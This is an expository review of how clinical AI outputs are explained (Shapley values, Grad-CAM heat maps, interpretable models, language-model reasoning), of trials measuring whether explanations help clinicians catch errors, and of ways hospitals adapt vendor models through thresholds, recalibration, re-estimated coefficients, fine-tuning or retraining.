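Doctors can learn from a model card how often the ward tool is right, but not why one patient scored 0.72. The four main ways to try to explain an individual output are to divide the score among the items in the patient's data, mark the parts of an image that influenced the result, use a model simple enough to read, and have a language model write out reasons. An explanation is useful if it helps clinicians correct more wrong outputs (a higher c) or wrongly override fewer right ones (a lower f), without making the other rate worse.

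### Dividing a score among the patient's data

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from two inputs, age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Without either input, the model predicts a baseline risk of 10%. It predicts 25% from lactate alone, 15% from age alone and 40% from both. Together the inputs add 30 percentage points, but how much each one adds depends on which the model receives first.

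| Order of inputs | Added by lactate | Added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Age, then lactate | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

The averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The screen would show "lactate +20, age +10", which adds up to the full 30 points. With more inputs, the rule is the same:

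contribution of an input = the average, over all possible orders, of the change in the prediction when that input is added

Two inputs have two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) usually estimate each input's average contribution across all orders. To leave an input out, they often substitute values from other patients, and the choice of those patients affects the result. If the comparison patients were all about the same age as the patient, age would contribute almost nothing.

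The two totals don't show that lactate and age interact. Lactate alone adds 15 points and age alone adds 5, so the other 10 come from having both, and the Shapley method splits them equally. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used an extension that reports combinations separately. For this patient it would show 15 points for lactate, 5 for age and 10 for the combination, which is more informative but gives the doctor more to read.

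Neither version shows what causes the risk. A contribution of 20 points from lactate doesn't mean that lowering the patient's lactate would cut the risk by 20 points, because lactate may only be a sign of the underlying illness. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn that clinicians may mistake such correlations for causes.

The numbers don't show that the prediction is correct either, since they add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong. If the laboratory had swapped two blood samples, the screen would still show "lactate +20". But a doctor who saw that line beside a warm, alert patient might repeat the test. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the clinician can check.

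### Heat maps, readable models and written reasons

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The most common method is Grad-CAM, used in 20 of the 51 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). An image-reading network produces internal maps, each showing where a certain visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each pattern affects the diagnosis, weights the maps accordingly and adds them together. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the model's score changes.

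Both methods show where the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a map that highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes the model used it. The model might instead have responded to a ruler or a surgical skin mark in the same area.

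A readable model serves as its own explanation. For example, a hypothetical score might give two points for high lactate, one for age over 75 and one for low blood pressure, and raise an alert at three points. A nurse can recalculate the score by hand and see which facts triggered the alert. Amann and colleagues give regression formulas and decision trees as typical readable models, but note that they stay readable only while they are small. A clinician could not follow a tree with thousands of branches at the bedside.

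Some systems are partly interpretable. The 2024 skin-cancer system from Chanda and colleagues searches for features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. A dermatologist can't see how the network detected the dots, but can check whether they are there and whether the diagnosis follows from the features found.

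Language models can write explanations of their outputs in ordinary sentences. Developers often prompt them to work through a case step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The result looks like a colleague's reasoning, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what determined the diagnosis. A model can also write a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

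### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the model's output. Researchers test this by changing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels marked by their heat maps and measured how much the model's score changed. If scrambling the marked tenth of an image cut a melanoma score from 0.90 to 0.35, while scrambling another tenth cut it only to 0.85, the map would probably be faithful. The second measurement is needed because scrambling any patch could change the score, since the result looks unlike anything in the training data.

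Testers can check a language model's written reasons in a similar way. If the explanation lists a shadow on the lung as decisive, a tester can remove the shadow from the case and ask again. If the diagnosis stays the same, that suggests the shadow was not decisive, though the remaining findings may have been enough by themselves.

A faithful explanation can look absurd to a doctor. If a model relies on rulers in photographs to detect melanoma, a faithful map will highlight the ruler, and the developer can then fix the model. Developers can examine hundreds of these maps before release, so they can spot a pattern much more easily than a doctor with one patient can.

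Efforts to make explanations more sensible can remove this benefit. He et al. asked three specialists to review the explanations for an insulin-dosing model, then added rules that made the explanations fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the new rules, the explanation listed it as raising the dose.

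With the rules, the share of the experts' most important factors that appeared in the explanation's top ten also rose, from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model really had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the new explanation would hide the fault. Agreement with experts shows that an explanation is plausible, but a hospital needs separate evidence that it is faithful to the model.

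### Validation, readable models or explanations

Some researchers doubt that hospitals should rely on explanations at all. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods can't be trusted to explain individual decisions and that rigorous validation should come first. On this view, doctors most need evidence that the tool works on similar patients.

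*Beware explanations from AI in health care* applies a similar argument to regulation. Many authorised devices use black-box models, whose inner workings people can't follow. A legal duty to explain these models would in practice mean adding explanations after the fact. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Amann and colleagues point out that the imitation may be wrong for some patients, and that a vendor could design explanations that look trustworthy but leave out whatever would raise doubts.

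The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts after-the-fact explanations, but her remedy is to use readable models for high-stakes decisions. The partly readable system from Chanda and colleagues suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small, although critics usually object that readable models are less accurate, especially with images. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

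That system did less well on new images than its developers wanted, because it could learn only from images that experts had labelled feature by feature. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues therefore let the next version learn from unlabelled images as well (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025). It generalises better, but it predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs. The features on the screen therefore no longer determine the diagnosis, so the new version meets less of what Rudin asks for.

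A readable model could be worth using even if it were less accurate. Suppose a black-box tool is right in 92% of cases, and clinicians correct 30% of its errors but change 4% of its right outputs to wrong ones. Their combined accuracy is 90.7%. With a readable tool that is right 88% of the time, combined accuracy would be 93.4% if clinicians corrected 60% of its errors and changed 2% of its right outputs to wrong ones. The argument depends on whether readability improves clinicians' judgement that much. But Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people can be less likely to notice a transparent model's errors, perhaps because they have too much information to process.

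Supporters of explanations reply that validation results are averages and can't show whether a single output is correct. Chanda and colleagues agreed in 2024 that thorough validation is important, but argued that doctors also need understandable explanations for their trust to be justified.

A case from Copenhagen lends this reply some support. An AI system there monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Amann and colleagues report that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests by themselves, and that the system alone found more and found them faster, sometimes by minutes. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers with the system did not recognise significantly more cases than those without it, because they rarely acted adequately on its alerts.

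The system gave no reasons for its alerts, which may have made dispatchers less willing to trust it. But it also raised many false alarms, and cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, so the dispatchers may have been reacting to the false alarms instead. A dispatcher on a live call also has little time to read an explanation. The case shows that validation doesn't always persuade users, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have persuaded them. The European Commission's expert group on AI considered explainability useful but not essential if developers provide other forms of transparency.

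### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Experiments can settle part of this dispute, but only if they analyse right and wrong outputs separately. An explanation might make clinicians more likely to agree with the tool whether or not it is right. Suppose the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, clinicians wrongly override 10% of the right outputs and correct 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they wrongly override 6% and correct 40%. They keep 36 more right outputs and miss 10 more errors, so accuracy rises by 2.6 percentage points even though they catch fewer of the tool's errors.

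If dataset shift then cut the tool's accuracy to 70%, the same change in behaviour would lead clinicians to accept 28 more correct outputs and 30 more wrong ones. An explanation that helped when the hospital bought the tool would now do slightly more harm than good, just when clinicians most need to notice mistakes.

Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, so the improvement it found could come entirely from greater agreement. Higher trust isn't clearly a benefit either. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research suggesting that good explanations may partly restore trust lost through a tool's unreliability, but patients may be safer when doctors distrust an unreliable tool.

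### Heat maps and named features in experiments

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of explanations alongside a flawed model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

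| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biases, in which a model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The map revealed the flaw, but clinicians had to work out that bone was the wrong place to look for pneumonia and that the prediction was therefore suspect, and evidently most of them did not.

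*Beyond Explainable AI* (2026) overstates this result. It cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can impair error detection and that developers should concentrate on ways to verify outputs. But accuracy fell further without the heat maps, so Jabbour's experiment shows that the heat maps failed to protect clinicians and gives no evidence that they added to the harm.

The two skin-cancer studies tested explanations that named a feature and showed where it was. In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and to 73.2% with the explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant, but adding the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their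 trust in the AI by about 18%. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 67.9% of cases with the explanation and 63.0% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but these figures give no sign that the explanations helped clinicians notice the AI's errors.

In the 2025 study, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images in each phase, so the average gain was less than half an image. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was not significant among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device (84.0% to 86.3%), but the study could easily have missed a real effect in a group that small.

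Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. The newer model was more accurate. The screen showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident, whereas the 2024 version had listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image. Practice may also have helped, because the explanations always came in the second phase, after the dermatologists had seen the same images.

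Eye tracking gave some idea of how much attention the explanations received. When the AI explained its diagnosis, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 16.7 points if they agreed with it and 22.7 if they disagreed, compared with 14.2 and 19.6 without explanations. The average stop lasted about 0.3 seconds, so explanations added roughly one second of looking per image. Disagreement added more, which suggests that the dermatologists examined images most closely when they already doubted the AI.

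Other imaging studies are mostly less encouraging about heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the further gain was not significant. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were wrong. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with showing the AI's result alone.

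The largest experiment on over-reliance that the review describes involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. People had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor method of generating them can't explain the result. Heat maps may also have no effect in real use. When an emergency department gave 45 doctors AI readings of chest X-rays with heat maps, the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

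### Written reasons and ranked lists in experiments

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received GPT-4's advice, either as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasons leading to one diagnosis.

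| Format of the advice | AI's first answer right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong first answers that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps doctors identify errors. But the AI itself got 16 of 20 cases right when prompted for step-by-step reasons, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. The one extra right answer over the single diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, even if the radiologists ignored the reasons.

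To check for this, the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a list and 94.0% with reasons. The reasons no longer had a significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues object that this check leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. In a separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI was right, the format with reasons still performed best. But with only 20 cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the format from the peculiarities of the few cases on which the AI's answers differed.

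Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, about the same share as those who saw a single diagnosis, so the reasons did not clearly help them reject errors. The reasons may have made right diagnoses more convincing, since radiologists followed more than 90% of the right diagnoses that came with reasons.

Ranked lists did much worse. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases, but when the first item was wrong, radiologists usually followed it anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Doctors learn in training to write a similar list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis, but reading someone else's list does not require the same thought.

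The effect of written reasons may also depend on the reader. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which Xu and colleagues compared several formats, including explanations from language models. Explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced primary care doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice. A format that is safe for experienced doctors could therefore be risky in an app for patients.

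### When the explanation is wrong

A study by He and colleagues tested what happens when a tool gives good advice with a bad explanation, using the insulin-dosing system that Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has run since December 2022. In the main part of the study, four junior and four more experienced clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared those doses with an expert panel's.

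Doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with the recommended dose and its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, although confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale. Junior clinicians benefited more than experienced ones.

For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that the screen paired items of the patient's data with the contributions of other items. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians still received the AI's real dose recommendation, and nobody told them that the explanations were false. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior clinicians affected most.

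The clinicians evidently read the explanations, since these changed their decisions. Junior clinicians gained most from good explanations but were also the most easily misled by bad ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only eight participants and ten shuffled cases. The measure of benefit also combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who chose a good dose but rightly felt less sure after reading a nonsensical explanation could have scored lower.

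### Designs that help clinicians reject errors

Most studies of explanations don't test whether they help clinicians catch errors. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured trust directly, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

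Both successful designs made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. A doctor looking at a possible fracture, for example, would see the best evidence for and against a break and have to choose between them. The other showed similar past cases in place of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the designs are promising but not proven to work across a hospital.

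A related design, the counterfactual, shows the smallest change that would have led to a different output. For the patient with high lactate, it might be "With a lactate of 1.5, this patient would not have triggered an alert." The doctor can then see which result to double-check. In the review's largest study, with 118 participants, counterfactual images scored higher than two kinds of heat map for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that it exposes errors.

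Explanations that name clinical features also seem better than heat maps, because a clinician can check whether the feature is present. Three small studies of prostate MRI are consistent with this. In one, radiologists found heat maps confusing and poorly placed. In another, heat maps did not help radiologists detect more tumours. In the third, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. The studies differed in other ways, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

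Many errors remain even with the better formats. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several ways of explaining X-ray diagnoses, with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each method. Physicians trusted the false diagnoses about half the time overall. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best method, which drew a box around the abnormality and added a written report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false.

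*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites contrary evidence from a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. That measure combines the two skills, so it could improve even if clinicians became worse at rejecting incorrect recommendations. The review also found reports of over-reliance when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

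On present evidence, a hospital that wants clinicians to catch errors should prefer explanations that give the case for and against a diagnosis, show comparable patients or name a finding the clinician can check. It should be wary of heat maps and ranked lists. Step-by-step reasons may improve overall accuracy, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them to expose mistakes.

A hospital can test an explanation design on stored cases with confirmed diagnoses before switching it on. Clinicians would review right and wrong outputs, some with explanations and some without, and the hospital would measure c and f separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in c from 50% to 65%, it would need about 170 readings of wrong outputs with explanations and 170 without. Seventeen clinicians could provide these by each reading 20 wrong outputs, mixed with perhaps 80 right ones so that they don't come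 to expect errors. If c fell while overall accuracy rose, the explanation would be making clinicians more likely to accept outputs, including wrong ones, and the hospital should ask the vendor to hide or replace it.

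## Ways to adapt a vendor's model to one hospital

Suppose the ward tool catches 45% of local patients with the disease instead of the 60% its vendor promised. Better explanations won't close that gap, so the hospital has to change the tool. The hospital could adjust only the threshold, or go as far as training a new model on its own records. Larger changes can fix more problems, but they need more local data and usually more access to the vendor's model.

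| Method | What changes | What the hospital needs | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score that triggers an alert | Scores and confirmed diagnoses of local patients | Too many or too few alerts | Wrong risks, poor ranking of patients |
| Recalibration | The conversion of the model's output into a risk | The same, with enough cases to estimate one or two numbers | Risks that are too high, too low, too extreme or too similar | Poor ranking |
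| Re-estimated coefficients | The weight of each input | The inputs as well, and many cases for each weight | Inputs that matter more or less than they did elsewhere | Important inputs that the model leaves out |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters of a neural network, starting from the vendor's values | The network itself, local data and technical staff | Unfamiliar equipment, patients or recording habits | Wrong or very scarce local diagnoses |
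| Training from scratch | Every parameter | Usually tens of thousands of patients | Almost any mismatch with the vendor's data | A shortage of local data |

Only the last three methods count as local retraining.

Evidence for any of the five methods is strongest when researchers test the adapted model on patients seen after those whose data they used to adapt it. A hospital will use the model on future patients, whose illnesses and treatment may differ. Testing it on other patients from the same months as the adaptation data can't show whether a gain will last.

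### Moving the threshold

To reset a threshold, a hospital can run the tool in silent mode, wait for the patients' diagnoses and then choose the score that gives the sensitivity it wants. A lower threshold catches more patients with the disease but raises more false alerts. Changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared this method with fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small neural network at each of four NHS trusts in England to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They then tested three versions of each network at the other three trusts: one unchanged, one with a new threshold chosen to catch 85% of infected local patients, and one fine-tuned on half of the local training data. The fine-tuned version also had a new local threshold.

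| Trust where tested | AUROC, unchanged or new threshold | AUROC, fine-tuned | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

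At Portsmouth, the unchanged networks missed about a third of infected patients. A new threshold cut that to about a fifth, and fine-tuning improved on that by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning improved the ranking everywhere, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. A hospital mainly worried about missed infections could have got most of the benefit from the threshold alone, if it could tolerate the extra false alarms.

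Only the Oxford test clearly used patients who arrived after the training data ended in June 2020. Those patients arrived between October 2020 and March 2021, and fine-tuning improved the AUROC least at Oxford. The other trusts divided a single set of patients into training and test groups. The "unchanged" networks also relied on some local data, because Yang and colleagues rescaled each trust's data using its own averages.

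Even choosing a threshold requires a reasonable number of cases. Bedfordshire had 30 infected patients to use for this. If a threshold catches 26 of 30, its true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 95%.

### Recalibration

Recalibration is useful when staff read the predicted risk itself and that risk is wrong. The usual formula is:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the model's predicted risk, p′ is the corrected risk, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number a raises or lowers all the risks, while b spreads them out or draws them together. The hospital estimates both with a logistic regression whose only input is the model's output.

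Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10%, but only 5% of local patients have the disease. The logit of 10% is −2.20 and the logit of 5% is −2.94, so with b left at 1, a is about −0.75. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a logit of −0.85. Adding a gives about −1.59, which corresponds to a risk of 17%. The same correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.47:

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after |
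|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.203 | 17% |
| 60% | 1.500 | 0.711 | 42% |

Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. In a real group, whose risks vary, a would have to be slightly further below zero to halve the average risk. If the hospital wants an alert at a true risk of 10%, it can recalibrate and keep the threshold at 10%, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 19%. Both options produce the same alerts, but only recalibration corrects the risk shown on the screen.

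Changing b helps when predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a developer fits a model to too few patients. Suppose a model predicts 2% for one group and 40% for another, but the observed rates are 4% and 25%. Setting a to −0.86 and b to 0.60 corrects both predictions and barely changes a prediction of 10%. The ranking of patients by predicted risk still doesn't change as long as b is positive.

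The UB-ROSC score predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. When researchers tested it in Taiwan, it needed mainly a change in the intercept, a. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* estimates that change at +0.71, which doubles the odds, so a prediction of 20% becomes 34%. The spread of the predictions was already about right.

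Correcting b can matter too, as it did for models that predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, correcting a brought the average predicted risk close to the observed rate but left the spread of predictions wrong. Correcting both gave the ideal calibration intercept and slope, exactly 0 and 1, but did not improve the AUROC. Fitting a and b guarantees these ideal values for the patients used in the fitting, so they are little evidence of how well calibrated the model will be for future patients.

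Recalibration can also leave errors that cancel out on average. If a model predicts 10% for everyone on two equally large wards, and the true rates are 5% and 15%, the average prediction is right, so *a* stays at 0 even though the model is wrong on both wards. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* therefore calls the result of such adjustments "weak" calibration. More accurate risks for each type of patient require revising the individual coefficients.

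### Why small samples favour small changes

A hospital estimates each new number from a limited set of patients, so each estimate carries some chance error. In the example above, if the 5% rate came from 1,000 patients, 50 of them with the disease, the 95% confidence interval for a would run from about −1.03 to −0.46. The corrected risk for the patient originally at 30% could then be anywhere from 13% to 21%. With only 100 patients and 5 cases, the range would be 8% to 33%, which is too wide to be much use.

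*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, tests recalibration with local samples of 100 and 500 patients. It records an attempt as failed if every patient in the sample has the same outcome. When 3% of patients have the predicted event, about one in 20 samples of 100 will contain no cases.

Re-estimating many numbers makes this problem worse, because the model fits chance patterns in the sample. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured this with a US model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated the model every quarter, using about 456 patients and 60 deaths each time, and tested it on the next quarter's patients.

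| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| a only | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| a and b | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| All coefficients | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Re-estimating every number in the model left only four deaths for each one and made the predictions far too extreme. With two years of new data for each update, or roughly 480 deaths, the fully re-estimated model's AUROC recovered to 0.601 and its slope to 0.57. Recalibration with a and b still did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 and a slope of 0.80.

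Recalibration suited this case because mortality had fallen from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%, and recalibration corrects for a change in the average. It would have worked less well if the effect of each input had changed. The model also ranked patients poorly to begin with, and recalibration did not improve the ranking.

A hospital also needs enough patients to check whether its model is calibrated. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives sample sizes for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital. Measuring the ratio of observed to expected cases to within about 11% takes 423 patients, 182 of whom deteriorate. Measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. About 43% of patients deteriorate in that example, but only 4% of the ward tool's patients have the disease, so measuring the ratio with the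 same precision would take about 7,700 patients, or nearly eight months of data at 1,000 patients a month.

### Re-estimating the coefficients

In a regression model, each input has a weight, called a coefficient, that determines how much it raises or lowers the patient's odds. A hospital can keep the vendor's list of inputs and estimate new weights from its own patients. Unlike recalibration, this can improve how the model ranks patients by risk.

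Quennelle, Malekzadeh-Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating predictive models on EHRs data*, fitted local weights for the IMPACT score, which predicts complications of cardiac catheterization in patients with congenital heart disease. US researchers had developed the score from 39,725 procedures. At the Necker children's hospital in Paris, its AUROC was 0.642 with the original weights and 0.719 with the local ones, compared with 0.752 in the US validation. The study calls the new version recalibrated, although changing the weights also changed how the score ranks patients by risk.

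The complication rate was 7.1% both at Necker hospital in Paris and in the original US data, so correcting the model's average prediction would not have fixed the problem. Some inputs mattered more at Necker. For example, having a single working ventricle multiplied the odds of a complication by 2.4 there, compared with 1.23 in the US model.

Retraining on a small local sample can make a model's weights less precise. Only 23 of the 2,980 patients at Necker had kidney failure, and the local estimate was that it multiplied the odds by 2.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 8.30. The original estimate was 2.16, with a much narrower interval from 1.69 to 2.76. The researchers had already merged several risk categories to reduce the number of weights they needed to estimate.

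They tested the new weights on 30% of the same group of patients, treated between 2010 and 2016, and don't report a test on later patients. That 30% would include only about 63 complications, so each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. Necker extracted its data automatically from patient records, whereas trained staff had collected the US data, so part of the gain may reflect differences in how the data were recorded rather than differences between the patients.

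### Fine-tuning a neural network

A neural network can have millions of parameters, far too many to estimate from scratch with a few hundred patients, so fine-tuning starts from the vendor's values. A program runs a batch of local cases through the network, measures the error, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Engineers can limit the change by taking small steps, stopping early or freezing some layers.

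Another option is to leave the original network untouched and train small added modules called adapters. *Task-Agnostic Continual Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* (2026) reports adapters for a chest X-ray model that add only 2.3 MB and have about 1,250 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning would change. Either way, the hospital must get the network's design and parameters, which a vendor may refuse to release, or let the vendor do the work.

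A network trained on a very large population can be a starting point for many predictions. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a network trained to predict the next entry in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They adapted it at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, for eight predictions, including death in hospital and readmission.

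The network turned each child's record into a list of numbers, and a small regression model trained at SickKids used those numbers to estimate risk. With the network unchanged, the average AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.855 for conventional models trained entirely at SickKids, but that difference could be due to chance. Further training the network on the hospital's records raised the average AUROC to 0.901, a statistically significant improvement over the conventional models.

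Adaptation did not help with every task. The conventional local model remained better at predicting stays of a week or more (0.866 against 0.839), perhaps because SickKids had about 4,300 such cases to train it on. The test patients came from the same set of records as the training patients, so the study does not show how well the gains lasted over time.

After the extra training, the network needed only 128 labelled examples per prediction to match conventional models trained on all the local data. But adapting the model is harder than this may sound. Half of the examples should be patients with the outcome, and only 92 of 37,960 SickKids patients developed severely low sodium. Finding 64 of them would take about 26,000 admissions. Guo and colleagues also used full-size local datasets to tune their settings, and the extra training used unlabelled records from a much larger group of patients.

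Routine fine-tuning consistently did worse than fully retraining the original model in a study of sepsis prediction in intensive care. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, moved models between one Swiss and two American databases, with 216,536 stays in all.

With up to 8,000 local stays, full retraining from the original model worked best, followed by training on the two sites' data combined. With the smallest samples, both methods beat fine-tuning and the unchanged model by up to 14% in AUROC. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation worked best. It trains on both sites' data while penalising differences in how the network represents the two sites' patients. Domain adaptation requires the original patients' data as well as the model, and a vendor may have no right to share that data.

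The researchers split their data by time, which makes the comparison more convincing than most. But they focused on how well the models ranked patients, so their results don't show which method estimates risk most accurately. Their "small" category also has a high upper limit, which an intensive care unit with 1,000 stays a year would need eight years to reach.

### Training from scratch

A model trained only on local data does not inherit patterns specific to another hospital, but it also learns nothing from the vendor's patient data. Tranchellini and colleagues measured how much local data it takes to compensate for the missing vendor data. The table gives AUROCs for one type of network.

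| Where tested | Unchanged model from elsewhere | Trained on 5% of local data | On 20% | On all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss hospital | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| Single US hospital | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| Many US hospitals | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.702 |

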